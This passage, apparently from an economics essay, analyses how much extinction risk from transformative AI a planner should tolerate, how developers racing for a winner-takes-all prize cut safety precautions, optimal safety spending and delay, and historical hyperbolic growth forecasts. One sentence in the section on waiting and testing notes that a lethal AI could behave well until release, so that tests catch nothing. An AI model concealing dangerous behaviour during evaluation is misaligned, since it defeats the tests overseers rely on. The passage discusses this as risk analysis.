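| θ | v implied by their tables | Tolerated risk | Earliest acceptable date of certain extinction | Tolerated risk if v = 6 | Earliest acceptable date if v = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 45% | 42 years | 59% | 34 years |
| 1.5 | 430 | 0.28% | 196 years | 16% | 63 years |
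| 2 | 47,000 | 0.001% | 379 years | 8% | 85 years |

At θ = 2, the tolerated risk rises nearly 7,000-fold, to a level close to Jones's 4.9 per cent. The remaining difference comes from the growth and discount rates. In the combined case, the planner at θ = 2 would accept a delayed risk of about 35 per cent instead of none.

Growiec and Prettner are right that a planner with θ above 1 is much more cautious than one with θ = 1. But their stronger conclusion, that such a planner would reject AI unless it were almost completely safe, no longer holds after the change of scale. A planner who expected a 10 per cent chance of extinction would then accept AI at θ = 1.5 and refuse it at θ = 2, whereas with the published figures the planner would refuse it in both cases.

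Jones bases his ratio of 6 on a rough empirical calculation. He values the life of a 40-year-old American with 40 years left at about 10 million dollars, or 250,000 dollars for each remaining year. Dividing that by annual consumption of about 40,000 dollars gives roughly 6. According to Stanford GSB (2026), the federal government generally uses 10 million dollars as the value of a life when it sets health, safety and environmental rules.

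Dividing the 10 million by 40 weights every remaining year equally, but a planner who discounts at 3 per cent gives later years less weight. At that rate, the 40 years are equivalent to only about 23 undiscounted years, each worth nearly 11 years' consumption. The tolerated risk is then about 45 per cent at θ = 1, 10 per cent at θ = 1.5 and 5 per cent at θ = 2. Growiec and Prettner's tables imply almost the same risk at θ = 1, so this calculation supports their figure for that case.

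Regulators apply the figure of 10 million dollars per life to small changes in risk. Jones (2025) extends it to a 1 per cent risk of death in *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?*, which implies a payment of 100,000 dollars per person, more than American output per head. Few people could pay that in one year, and willingness to pay might not rise in proportion to the risk. The ratio v also describes one rich country, so a planner for the whole world would need a different value for people on much lower incomes.

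### A better safe option

In this comparison, the only alternative to a takeover is growth of 1.75 per cent. In Growiec and Prettner's tree of scenarios, transformative AI under human control produces faster growth than that. If growth of 5 per cent were possible without the risk, a planner with v = 6 and a discount rate of 3 per cent would accept a risk of about 52 per cent at θ = 1, 10 per cent at θ = 1.5 and 4 per cent at θ = 2.

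The intermediate outcome that the filter claim rules out therefore affects the planner's decision even if it never leads to explosive growth. At θ = 2, having that outcome available halves the extinction risk the planner would accept. Growiec and Prettner argue that competition would soon destroy it. If so, the higher risk limits apply, but the slow path may not be available either.

### Discounting and future generations

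Growiec and Prettner write that a more patient planner tolerates more immediate risk. Their table supports this at θ = 1, where the tolerated risk rises from 34 per cent at a discount rate of 5 per cent to 88 per cent at a rate of 0.2 per cent. At θ = 2 the table shows the opposite. The pattern remains when a year of life is worth 6 years' consumption:

| θ | ρ = 0.2% | ρ = 1% | ρ = 3% | ρ = 5% |
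|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91% | 78% | 59% | 47% |
| 1.5 | 4% | 12% | 16% | 16% |
| 2 | 1% | 5% | 8% | 9% |

With θ = 1, the utility gap between the fast and slow paths widens for ever, so a patient planner has more to gain from fast growth. With θ = 2, utility on both paths approaches the same upper limit. Fast growth then only brings high utility sooner, which matters little to a patient planner, whereas extinction would eliminate all future utility.

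As the discount rate approaches zero, the tolerated risk at any θ above 1 also approaches zero. Jones obtains this result even for infinite consumption, provided that AI doesn't lengthen life. If it does, a low discount rate can raise the tolerated risk instead. In his example with an effective rate of 0.55 per cent and θ = 2, the planner would accept a 3 per cent risk for a singularity. If AI also halves the death rate, the effective rate drops to 0.05 per cent and the tolerated risk rises to 91 per cent. Nearly all of that increase comes from the much larger future population that results when the birth rate stays fixed.

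A planner who adds up everyone's utility subtracts the population growth rate from the discount rate, because each later year contains more people, while a planner who cares only about average utility does not. With a discount rate of 3 per cent and population growth of 1 per cent, the first planner uses 2 per cent and the second uses 3 per cent. When θ is above 1.5, counting future people in full therefore makes the planner more cautious.

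A constant extinction risk from other causes works in the opposite direction, adding to the discount rate because humanity is less certain to have a future. AI might lower that risk by designing vaccines or enforcing nuclear disarmament, or raise it by helping someone design a pathogen. Suppose humanity could otherwise expect to last 10,000 years, which means an extinction risk of 0.01 per cent a year. If AI removed that risk, a planner who discounted at 1 per cent would accept a one-off extinction risk of about 1 per cent for this benefit alone. Growiec and Prettner judge that the risk from misaligned AI is several orders of magnitude greater than the risk AI might remove.

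### From individual death to extinction

The value of 10 million dollars comes from decisions about individual deaths. Jones applies it to extinction by treating a 10 per cent chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10 per cent of the population. Each person faces the same risk in both cases. He acknowledges that many people do not consider the two outcomes equally bad, and that their view could lead to lower limits on acceptable risk.

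Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, give a formal reason for treating individual death and extinction differently. People can partly protect themselves against their own death by having children, but nobody's descendants survive extinction. Suppose 1 per cent of people die each year from ordinary causes and the yearly risk of extinction is 0.1 per cent. A purely selfish person adds the two risks and discounts the future at about 1.1 per cent a year. For a family line in which births exactly replace deaths, the discount rate is only 0.1 per cent.

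For a selfish person, a rise of 1 percentage point in the ordinary death rate is identical to an equal rise in the extinction hazard. A family line has no reason to change its discount rate when the ordinary death rate rises, as long as births keep pace. If the extinction hazard rises by 1 percentage point, however, the family line's discount rate goes from 0.1 to 1.1 per cent, and its expected future shrinks from 1,000 years to 91.

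Growiec and Prettner also consider a gene's-eye view, in which a child carries only half of a parent's genes, so a birth replaces only part of what a death removes. Ordinary mortality therefore matters more than it does for the family line. Children still offer some protection against it, but they offer none against extinction.

What people will pay to reduce their own risk of death therefore probably understates what they would pay to prevent extinction, though by an unknown amount. If the loss from extinction were twice as large as the formula assumes, every tolerated risk in the tables would halve.

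In their work on p(doom), Growiec and Prettner suggest allowing for a greater aversion to extinction by adding to the discount rate. That doesn't work for an immediate risk, because at θ = 2 a higher discount rate makes the planner accept more risk. Giving extinction its own penalty, as in the halving example, makes the planner accept less.

The paradox in their title is that people who recognise a higher extinction risk discount the future more and so have less reason to invest in preventing extinction. This is true of small reductions in the risk but not of removing it. With constant utility, a discount rate of 1 per cent and an extinction hazard of 1 per cent a year, the future is worth 50 discounted years, and cutting the hazard by 0.1 percentage points adds 2.6. With a hazard of 3 per cent, the future is worth 25 years and the same cut adds only 0.6. But removing the hazard adds 50 years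 in the first case and 75 in the second.

### How far the evidence on θ reaches

Growiec and Prettner prefer values of θ above 1 because most of the estimates they cite are above 1. Those estimates describe how individuals respond to ordinary changes in income and interest rates. Growth of 30 per cent a year would multiply consumption about 8,000-fold in 30 years, and nobody has observed how much people value consumption at that level. A utility function could behave like θ = 1.5 near today's incomes and still have no upper limit far above them, or the reverse. Economists cannot distinguish these cases using the data, although the tolerated risk differs greatly between them.

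The standard utility function also uses θ to represent both how willing people are to let consumption vary over time and how willing they are to gamble. Growiec and Prettner point out that these attitudes may differ, and that neither need match humanity's willingness to risk extinction. More general functions, called Epstein–Zin–Weil preferences, separate the first two attitudes, but someone would still have to choose the parameter values.

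Growiec and Prettner expect a few political leaders and company heads to make the decision, rather than a planner who weighs everyone's welfare, and suspect that these leaders are unusually willing to take existential risks. They treat the results for θ at or below 1 as partly allowing for this. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* finds that risks of a few per cent could easily be rational for humanity to take, and that selfish decision-makers should accept larger ones even if they value their own survival.

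## Safety spending, delay and competition between developers

Several companies and governments develop AI, and any of them could release TAI without asking the others. A civilisation could therefore cross the threshold at a level of risk that a planner would refuse, as would the developers if they decided together.

### What the winner would gain

Growiec notes that digital products are expensive to develop but almost free to copy, so the firm with the most customers has the lowest cost per customer. Economists call this increasing returns to scale. It tends to produce winner-takes-all markets, in which one firm captures most of the sales and can then keep rivals out. Today such a firm might dominate internet search or office software, but the first firm with TAI could have an advantage in every industry at once.

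If nobody can change a TAI's goals after its release, the winning developer also imposes its own preferences on humanity's entire future. A developer that distrusts its rivals then has a reason to hurry even if it doesn't care about money.

The winner gets this second prize only if it has solved alignment. A developer that shared Growiec's view that a misaligned TAI means almost certain disaster would gain nothing by finishing first with an unsafe system. The incentive to race therefore depends on developers overestimating the safety of their own systems or fearing a rival's victory about as much as a disaster.

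Growiec also points to the unilateralist's curse, which arises when any one of several actors can take a risky step, so the most optimistic one decides for all. Suppose ten developers each have a 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging a lethal system to be safe. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one releases it is 1 − 0.9^10, or 65 per cent. If they all rely on the same flawed tests, the chance is closer to 10 per cent.

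### A race between two developers

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between n teams to build AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s finishes first. Its AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

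A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. When e = 0, a team does not mind who wins, and when e = 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. If a team cuts its precautions slightly, each unit of the cut raises its chance of winning by 1/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s·e. The cut also makes its AI more dangerous, which matters only if it wins, and it wins with probability 1/n. The gain and the loss balance when

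s = μ/(e·n)

or at s = 1 if the formula gives more than 1. No team can then do better by changing its own choice, a situation that economists call a Nash equilibrium.

The table works through the case of two teams with μ = 1 and e = 1.

| Choices | A's chance of winning | Payoff to A | Payoff to B | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both choose s = 1 | 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0% |
| A cuts to s = 0.9, B stays at 1 | 60% | 0.54 | 0.41 | 6% |
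| Both choose s = 0.5 (equilibrium) | 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 50% |

If both developers start with complete safety, A gains by cutting a tenth of its precautions. B then has a reason to cut its own, and the cuts continue until both have given up half. Neither is more likely to win than at the start, but each has lost half its expected payoff, and the risk of disaster has risen from zero to 50 per cent.

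The risk is 80 per cent with five teams instead of two. With two teams and enmity of 0.5, it is zero, because a team that would be fairly content with its rival's success has less reason to cut precautions. The risk also falls as μ rises, because a small cut in precautions seldom decides the race when skill varies widely.

Information about capabilities makes the race more dangerous. If μ is 4 and two fully hostile teams know neither their own capability nor each other's, both choose complete safety. If each knows only its own capability, the risk is 8 per cent, because a team that knows it is weak takes fewer precautions. If each knows both capabilities, the risk is 23 per cent, because the leader knows when its rival is close behind and cuts its precautions enough to stay ahead.

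These percentages are not forecasts. Armstrong and colleagues let the teams choose only once and assume that every precaution slows a team down. Some safety work makes products more reliable and so helps a developer compete, which would weaken the result. The model does show that a race can end in disaster without malice or mistakes, among teams that all assign a disaster a payoff of zero.

### Private and social cost

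In *The economics of human extinction*, a May 2026 lecture published by the Australian Treasury, the economist and Australian minister Andrew Leigh argues that preventing extinction benefits society far more than it benefits anyone who pays for it. The race between developers is one example of this gap.

Suppose that releasing a system a year early earns a company a billion dollars and adds 0.1 percentage points to the probability of extinction. At the American government's usual value of 10 million dollars a life, the added risk costs 340 million Americans 3.4 trillion dollars. The same risk costs the company's 5,000 employees and owners 50 million dollars, so the release is profitable even after the company counts the danger to its own people.

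Courts usually close such gaps by making companies pay for the harm they cause, but the threat of a lawsuit cannot deter a company from risking extinction, because nobody would be left to sue. A tax charged in advance could work, and Jones raises the possibility of taxing AI chips to pay for safety research.

Leigh gives five reasons why markets and governments underinvest in prevention:

- People not yet born bear most of the loss but cannot vote, sue or pay for protection.
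- Each country can leave the expense of prevention to others.
- Profits and military advantage reward dangerous capabilities more than they reward defences against them.
- There is no long record of past cases from which to estimate the risk, so governments may underestimate it.
- Successful prevention is invisible, and voters reward politicians for handling a crisis more than for avoiding one.

The first reason matters only to someone who values future lives for their own sake, but the others apply even if people care only about themselves.

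### How much to spend

Jones asks how much a purely selfish population should spend on reducing the risk from AI. He starts from Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3 per cent and led Americans to give up nearly 4 per cent of a year's output, mostly by limiting their own activity. He does not claim this was the right amount.

In his baseline case, Jones assumes that AI carries a 1 per cent risk of extinction, which people face once, ten years from now. Safety spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a full year's output would remove half of the removable part. He values a remaining life at 180 years' consumption, sets θ to 2 and gives no weight to future generations. He finds that society should spend 15.8 per cent of its output on safety in each of the ten years, which would reduce the risk from 1 to 0.67 per cent.

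The best amount of safety spending falls to 5.9 per cent of output if only a fifth of the risk is removable, and to 7.2 per cent if spending a year's output would remove only a fifth of the removable part. Jones then ran ten million simulations with varying assumptions. The best amount averaged 8.1 per cent of output, but it was zero in a third of the runs, those where the risk was small or spending was ineffective.

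These results, from the March 2025 version of the paper, seem far too high for a 1 per cent risk. Spending 15.8 per cent of output for ten years costs 1.58 years' output and lowers the risk by a third of a percentage point. After ten years and with discounting, a remaining life is worth about 122 years' consumption, so the reduction is worth only about 0.4 years' output, a quarter of the cost. The discrepancy arises because Jones measures the value of life in units of one year's consumption but spending as a share of ten years' output, and compares the two without converting them.

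With matching units and Jones's other assumptions unchanged, a selfish population would spend nothing on safety if the risk were 1 per cent. It would spend 8.3 per cent of output each year at a risk of 5 per cent, and 15.8 per cent at a risk of 10 per cent. In a survey that Jones cites, AI researchers' median estimate was 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the question. His case for very large spending therefore holds for people who accept those estimates. At a risk of 1 per cent, it holds only if people have some concern for the future. If they count one more generation, the best amount is about 2.7 per cent of output.

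The same equation shows how much free-riding would reduce safety spending. If the risk is 10 per cent, the world as a whole would choose to spend 15.8 per cent of its output. A country with a quarter of world output, acting alone and counting only its own citizens, would spend about 1.5 per cent of its output, and a country with a fifth would spend nothing.

Growiec and Prettner calculate how much consumption a planner would give up, every year for ever, to make a dangerous TAI safe. With θ = 1, growth of 30 per cent and a discount rate of 3 per cent, the planner would give up 87.5 per cent of consumption to remove a 10 per cent risk of immediate extinction. The planner would give up 25 per cent to remove a 1 per cent risk of immediate extinction and a further 1 per cent risk of extinction after 50 years.

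The high value of life implied by the other tables has little effect here. If a year of life is worth 6 years' consumption, the 87.5 per cent falls to 80 per cent. The sacrifice is tolerable because consumption grows so fast. At 30 per cent a year, it rises eightfold in seven years, so someone who gives up seven-eighths of it is always just seven years behind where they would have been. The 87.5 per cent is the most the planner would pay for complete safety. A sensible research budget could be much smaller, since nobody knows whether any amount of money could buy it.

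Figures for safety spending are scarce and old. Growiec and Prettner cite an estimate that about 50 million dollars was spent in 2020 on reducing catastrophic risks from AI, while developers spent billions on making AI more capable. They also cite a count of about 400 people working on alignment worldwide in 2022. Both numbers have surely risen. One per cent of American output is about 290 billion dollars, and even a hundredfold increase in safety spending, to 5 billion dollars, would be less than 2 per cent of that.

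Growiec and Prettner call the shortfall colossal. The ideal budget is uncertain because it depends on how effective the spending is, and Jones has no data on that. The case for spending more than 5 billion dollars is stronger than the case for spending any particular share of output. At 10 million dollars a life, and counting only Americans now alive, another 5 billion dollars pays for itself if it lowers the probability of extinction by 1.5 in a million.

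### When waiting teaches something

Society can also reduce risk by adopting a technology slowly. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, study a technology that raises productivity in many sectors but may turn out to be harmful. In their model, society learns about the technology over time, and the best path of adoption starts slowly and then speeds up.

In a simplified example, a sector's old technology yields 100 a year and the new one 125. People think the new technology is equally likely to be dangerous or harmless. If it is dangerous, it has a 10 per cent chance of causing a disaster each year, and after a disaster the sector has an even chance of being unable to switch back. Using the new technology for a year therefore gains 25 but carries a 2.5 per cent chance (0.5 × 0.1 × 0.5) of a lasting loss. The sector should adopt it only if that loss would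 be below 1,000, which is ten years of the old technology's output.

After ten years without a disaster, the probability that the technology is dangerous falls from 50 to 27 per cent, and the acceptable loss rises to about 1,860. After twenty years, the probability is 12 per cent and the acceptable loss is about 4,200. Sectors where the technology could do little damage therefore adopt it first. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in their *Online Appendix*, give a general formula for the acceptable loss that also allows for growth in both technologies.

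In the published version of *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, faster growth in a new technology's productivity is a reason to adopt it more slowly if the possible damage is large and proportional to that productivity. Waiting a year gives up one year's gain, whereas an irreversible disaster causes a loss that grows for ever along with the technology. At a discount rate of 5 per cent, a yearly loss that starts at 1 is worth 33 today if it grows by 2 per cent a year, and 100 if it grows by 4 per cent.

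Companies adopt a technology too quickly when they do not bear all of the damage it may cause. A single rule for every sector helps but is generally not enough, because the possible damage differs between sectors. According to Quartz's *The economic case for slowing down AI*, the best policy in the model may combine a tax on machine learning with restrictions on its use in particular sectors.

In the example, waiting is informative because a dangerous technology would have had a 63 per cent chance of causing a disaster within ten years. If the harm appears only once many people use the technology, waiting ten years reveals nothing. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence* summarises Joshua Gans's version of this objection. He argues that some effects of AI, such as whether it replaces workers, are hard to assess without deploying it, so slowing down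 makes little sense as long as society can reverse the deployment later.

That condition fails completely when the outcome is extinction. Deployment would show whether a TAI was lethal, but if it was, nobody would survive to use the result. Developers therefore have to learn from weaker systems or from tests before release. Suppose 10 per cent of TAI designs are lethal and a test catches 80 per cent of those without rejecting any safe ones. A design that passes has a 2.2 per cent chance of being lethal. The planner with θ = 2 in the previous section, who tolerated a risk of about 8 per cent, would refuse an untested design but accept one that had passed. If a lethal AI can behave well until its release, the test catches nothing and the risk stays at 10 per cent, however many years testing continues.

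### What delay costs

Delaying TAI also delays any good it would do. Growiec thinks the best possible future is one with a well-aligned TAI, partly because it would make people less vulnerable to other dangers. He therefore prefers slower progress and much more safety research to a complete halt, which he also expects developers to violate. Caution can also suppress useful work. Gans (2024) cites Galasso and Luo, who found that patenting on medical implants fell by 35 per cent after a possible extension of product liability.

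The welfare formula can be used to calculate the welfare lost by waiting to release TAI. In one example, growth is 30 per cent with TAI and 1.75 per cent without, the discount rate is 3 per cent, and a year of life is worth 6 years' consumption. Releasing TAI today is assumed to carry a 10 per cent risk of extinction, and the years of waiting are assumed to be safe.

With θ = 2, a ten-year delay is better than immediate release if it lowers the risk to 9.5 per cent or less. Very fast growth adds little to this planner's utility, and the ten extra years of safe life are valuable in themselves. With θ = 1, the longest delay worth accepting is about six years, even if it removes the risk entirely. People who agree on the danger and on what research can achieve may therefore disagree about a pause because they value extreme wealth differently. The acceptable delay is shorter if other dangers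 threaten humanity in the meantime.

### Whether competitors can hold back

In the race between two hostile teams, greater safety by one team alone achieves little. If A returns to complete safety while B stays at s = 0.5, A's chance of winning falls from 50 to 12.5 per cent and its payoff halves. The risk of disaster falls only from 50 to 44 per cent, because B now wins most of the time. If both return to complete safety, each doubles its payoff and the risk disappears. Each team can then gain, however, by reducing its own safety again.

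A team far enough ahead can be cautious even if its rivals are not. When all teams know each other's capabilities, the leader takes complete precautions if its lead is at least e. A pause by a developer with a long lead is therefore weak evidence that close competitors could pause, much weaker than a pause by a developer with a rival just behind it.

Scientists have agreed to pause research before. Growiec mentions the 1975 moratorium on recombinant DNA research, which combines genes from different organisms. That agreement came before the technology had a large market. In March 2023, an open letter called for a six-month pause in training AI systems larger than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model at the time. In his 2024 paper, Growiec saw no sign that the letter had slowed the leading developers. But the letter included no way to check compliance and no penalty for ignoring it, so its failure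 is weak evidence of how a binding agreement would fare.

Armstrong and colleagues suggest that developers could reduce enmity by merging, sharing discoveries or agreeing on common aims, and that such ties could also support an agreement on safety. Secrecy about capabilities makes the race safer but hinders the trust that an agreement needs. Knowing each other's capabilities makes developers take risks, but to enforce an agreement they need to know about each other's precautions instead. An outside inspector could report whether a system met a safety standard without revealing how capable it was.

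## Long-run data on population and output

Transformative AI does not exist yet, so its effect on growth cannot be observed, but the historical record shows whether growth has sped up before. World output grew by about 0.04 per cent a year between 10,000 BCE and the year 1, and by more than 3 per cent a year over the past half-century. Since 1960, several researchers have fitted curves to this acceleration and extended them to the date at which they reach infinity. If such curves reliably predicted a break in this century, the filter claim would gain support that doesn't depend on any theory of AI.

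### The population curve of 1960

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot collected 24 estimates of world population between the time of Christ and 1958. Biologists often assume that crowding slows a population's growth. The three authors argued that people differ from fruit flies in a bottle because they communicate, so a larger population can cooperate better against hunger and other dangers and may grow faster. They therefore used the hyperbolic equation, with the number of people N in place of output. The constants that fitted the data best gave

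N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where t is the date in years. The exponent is so close to 1 that the population is roughly 179 billion divided by the number of years left. The typical error over two thousand years was about 7 per cent.

The predicted date, 13 November 2026, had a margin of error of 5.5 years either way, so naming a day was a joke. According to Sciencing's *How A 1960's Physicist Predicted The World Is Going To End*, 13 November was supposedly von Foerster's birthday. Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* (1960) reported that he also did not believe the population would become infinite. The paper's practical message was that birth rates had to fall by about half, to a little over two children per family.

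The table compares the curve with the population figures that Roodman compiled. The last figure is an estimate that adds 75 million people a year to the 2020 population of 7.79 billion.

| Year | Curve of 1960 (billions) | Population (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 6.9 |
| 2019 | 23 | 7.6 |
| 2026 | 205 | about 8.2 |

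For three decades the population was larger than the formula predicted. In 1987 Umpleby published a note in Science entitled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule", and Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026*, found that the population was still ahead in 1994, halfway to the predicted date. After that, the formula's predictions rose much faster than the population. For early October 2026, five weeks before the predicted date, the formula gives about 1.7 trillion people. Even if the date at which it reaches infinity is moved to 2032, the late end of the error margin, it gives 29 billion for the start of 2026.

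The demographic change behind this failure began while the fit still looked good, and two thousand years of data contained no sign of it. Population growth peaked at 2.1 per cent a year in 1968 and has since halved, according to Coefficient Giving. Women had an average of 5.0 children in the early 1950s and 2.5 in the late 2010s.

### Kremer's explanation

In 1993, the economist Michael Kremer proposed an economic explanation for the curve. More people have more ideas, and everyone can use an idea once somebody has had it, so technology improves faster in a larger population. Better technology produces more food, and for most of history people responded by having more surviving children, which kept income per head near subsistence. Faster technological progress therefore meant faster population growth.

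A simple version shows how this leads to a hyperbola. Suppose output is A·N^(2/3), where A is technology, N is population and the exponent is below 1 because land is fixed. If income per head stays constant, A must be proportional to N^(1/3), so each 1 per cent rise in A supports about 3 per cent more people. If technology grows at the rate cN, where c is a constant, population then grows at the rate 3cN. This is the hyperbolic equation with b = 1, where b measures how strongly size feeds back into growth.

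Kremer used population estimates going back a million years. Roodman reports that Kremer estimated b at 1.22 for the period up to 1960, with a standard error of 0.11. This is somewhat above the 1.01 implied by the 1960 curve.

Kremer also tested the mechanism by comparing regions that rising seas separated at the end of the last ice age. The peoples of the Old World, the Americas, Australia and Tasmania then had almost no contact until about 1500. If more people produce more ideas, the larger regions should have advanced further. Kremer found that technology and population density did follow the order of size, with the Old World first and Tasmania last. Four regions would fall in the predicted order by chance once in 24 times. But the regions also differed in their crops, animals and geography, and four cases are too few to separate these influences from population size. Roodman looked into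 fitting separate curves to the continents and gave up, partly because his source has only seven population estimates for the Americas up to 1500.

Kremer's test supports the claim that more people produce more ideas. After 1960, population growth slowed because richer parents had fewer children, so new ideas no longer led to more people. Machines that could do research would restore the feedback, since a richer economy could build more of them. People who expect an AI-driven explosion are therefore still interested in the old acceleration, but their forecast depends on these machines rather than on the historical trend.

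### A hyperbola with random shocks

A smooth curve has no room for plagues, wars or lucky inventions. Roodman added them to a model of world output, which he considers a better measure of the capacity to innovate than population. His series starts in 10,000 BCE with 4 million people living on 400 dollars a year each, or 1.6 billion dollars in all. It ends in 2019 with 73.6 trillion, also in 1990 dollars. He built and used the model in five steps:

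1. **Growth and loss.** Output Y follows dY/dt = aY^(1+b) − dY. The first term is hyperbolic growth, and d is the rate at which tools wear out and knowledge disappears. If b is positive, there is a critical level of output, (d/a)^(1/b). An economy above it reaches infinity in finite time, and one below it shrinks towards zero.
2. **Shocks.** The equation becomes dY = (aY^(1+b) − dY)dt + nY^(1+b/2)dW, where dW is a random draw with an average of zero and n sets the size of the shocks. An early invention raises Y, which raises later growth, so its effect builds up over the centuries.
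3. **Solution.** Replacing Y with X = Y^(−b) turns this into an equation that financial economists already use, in which infinite output corresponds to X = 0. Its solution gives the probability of every level of output after any interval. Roodman needed this because the gaps in his data range from nine years to 5,000.
4. **Fit.** He chose the constants that make each observation as probable as possible, given the one before it.
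5. **Simulation.** He ran the fitted equation thousands of times, from 10,000 BCE and from 2019.

In Roodman's preferred sample, b is 0.55 with a standard error of 0.05. Starting from 2019, the median date at which output reaches infinity is 2047, with a standard error of 8 years. The probability that output never reaches infinity is about 1 in 10^69. Simulated histories that begin in 10,000 BCE vary far more. Of the twenty that Coefficient Giving shows, one explodes by 3000 BCE and others still have not exploded by 5000 CE. Actual output mostly stays between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulations.

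The forecast date of 2047 is less certain than its standard error suggests. At the output of 2019, the fitted equation gives growth of about 7 per cent a year, but world output grew by 2.9 per cent. At 7 per cent, the time to infinity, 1/(b·g0), is 25 years, close to Roodman's median. With the actual growth rate and the same b, it is 63 years, which moves the date to about 2082. The 2047 forecast therefore assumes that growth will quickly return to the fitted curve.

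The shocks do not match recent experience either. At 2019 output, the fitted equation implies random swings in growth with a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points a year. In Roodman's annual data since 1950, growth has always been between −1 and just over 7 per cent. He acknowledges that he chose the form of the shock term to make the equation solvable, and that it may overstate or understate how random history is.

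### Explosion, collapse or both

Roodman uses a second model, which has no random shocks, to support his reading of the infinity as a sign of instability. Technology, capital, population and skills together produce output, and part of the output goes back into each of them. Steady growth almost never occurs in this model. Standard growth models produce steady growth because some of their inputs, usually technology and labour, grow at a fixed rate set outside the model.

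In two of his simulations, a small difference in starting inputs determines whether such an economy explodes or decays. Both start with plenty of people and little of anything else. When the other inputs start at 0.03117 units, the economy stagnates for thousands of years and then explodes around 1800. When they start at 0.03107 units, about 0.3 per cent lower, it decays.

He then added natural resources to the model, which renew slowly and which production uses up. Output still takes off, but the boom destroys the resources and output falls to zero. An economy whose growth speeds up further growth can therefore end in explosion or collapse, which is the closest the historical work comes to "accelerate or vanish".

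The acceleration in that result comes from data, but the collapse depends on rates of depletion and renewal that Roodman picked for illustration. It happens because nobody in the simulation reacts as resources run out. The collapse also follows the explosion, so it is not an alternative to it.

The model that Roodman did fit to history gives almost no support to a collapse from today's level of output. Its critical level of output is about 69 million dollars a year, and the world economy is a million times larger. Decline is a serious possibility only in the fits that go back a million years, to a population of 125,000. In one of these, 98 per cent of simulated histories end in decline, but the figure drops to 61 per cent when Roodman uses one observation per decade after 1950 instead of one per year. This estimate for the Stone Age deserves little trust because it depends so much on how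 often the twentieth-century data are sampled.

### Weak data and a rival reading

Two-thirds of the observations in the preferred sample date from before 1800. Estimates of early population are not independent, because authors have copied and adjusted each other's numbers. For income per head, Roodman assumed subsistence in 10,000 BCE and had estimates for only five dates between the year 1 and 1700. He filled most of the gaps by assuming that income rose and fell with population. His series therefore shows income falling after the Black Death, when historians believe it rose in Europe.

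Output grew 46,000-fold over the period, so even a threefold error of this kind at the start changes the overall picture little. When Roodman cut the oldest figures by almost two-thirds, and later ones by less, the median date moved from 2047 to 2050. Raising them by the same factors moved it to 2043. But these tests shift all the early figures in the same direction, so they do not show whether growth sped up gradually or in steps, which depends on the differences between neighbouring figures.

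In 2000, Hanson proposed that economic growth had risen in steps. Roodman describes Hanson's model of world output over two million years as a sum of exponential terms, each with its own constant growth rate. The fast-growing terms were present from the beginning but too small to notice. For example, if one part of an economy doubles every 1,000 years and another, which starts a million times smaller, doubles every 50 years, the second overtakes the first after about 1,050 years. Around that time, the whole economy's growth rate rises from 0.07 to 1.4 per cent a year, mostly within about three centuries, and stays there.

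Hanson linked such steps to toolmaking, farming and industry, and projected another in which output would double within days, a far greater acceleration than the tenfold one in the filter claim. The timing and size of this next step are highly uncertain because the projection is based on very few past transitions.

The next table compares growth rates calculated from Roodman's series with those his fitted equation gives, without shocks, at the middle level of output in each period.

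| Period | Actual growth per year | Growth on the fitted curve |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BCE–1 CE | 0.04% | 0.05% |
| 1–1700 | 0.10% | 0.25% |
| 1700–1820 | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 1820–1913 | 1.4% | 0.8% |
| 1913–1950 | 1.8% | 1.4% |
| 1950–1973 | 4.8% | 2.3% |
| 1973–2019 | 3.3% | 4.7% |

The last two rows are the strongest evidence against the hyperbola. Output rose 4.6-fold between 1973 and 2019. With b = 0.55, the growth rate should have more than doubled, but it stayed below its level of the 1950s and 1960s. Roodman found the same pattern in his own tests. Growth was surprisingly fast for his model in the nineteenth century and has been surprisingly slow recently. If the model were right, its errors should be random.

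He replies that growth has slowed before and then sped up again. The table partly supports him, because for seventeen centuries growth was less than half of what the curve predicts, and it later overtook the prediction. He adds that economists have no simple theory of why growth should be steady. Population growth in the United States has fallen to a quarter of its 1820s rate, yet income per head has kept rising at about 1.7 per cent a year. The slowdown could therefore be a pause. But if the curve can be wrong for centuries without being rejected, it cannot predict the date of an event to within decades.

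Roodman's statistics clearly reject a single exponential for the whole of history. He did not test his hyperbola against Hanson's series of exponentials, so the choice between them remains open.

### Dates that move

Johansen and Sornette (2001), in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, studied population and output since the year 0 and share prices since 1790. Their simplest equation has the form

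p(t) = A + B(T − t)^z

where T is the critical date and A, B and z are constants. It put the date at 2078 for population and at 2067 and 2068 for two American share indices. They did not consider these dates reliable, because curves with quite different dates fitted almost equally well. So they added waves that come closer and closer together as the date approaches, and arrived at 2052, give or take ten years, for both population and the economy.

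The agreement is less impressive than it sounds, because adding waves to a curve gives it more freedom to follow past ups and downs. For output and share prices, Johansen and Sornette also fitted the logarithm of the data, so the matching dates come from different kinds of curve. They interpret the singularity as a change of regime and suggest that this change may already have begun, since population growth peaked around 1970. Both faster and slower growth would then confirm the prediction, which makes it hard to refute.

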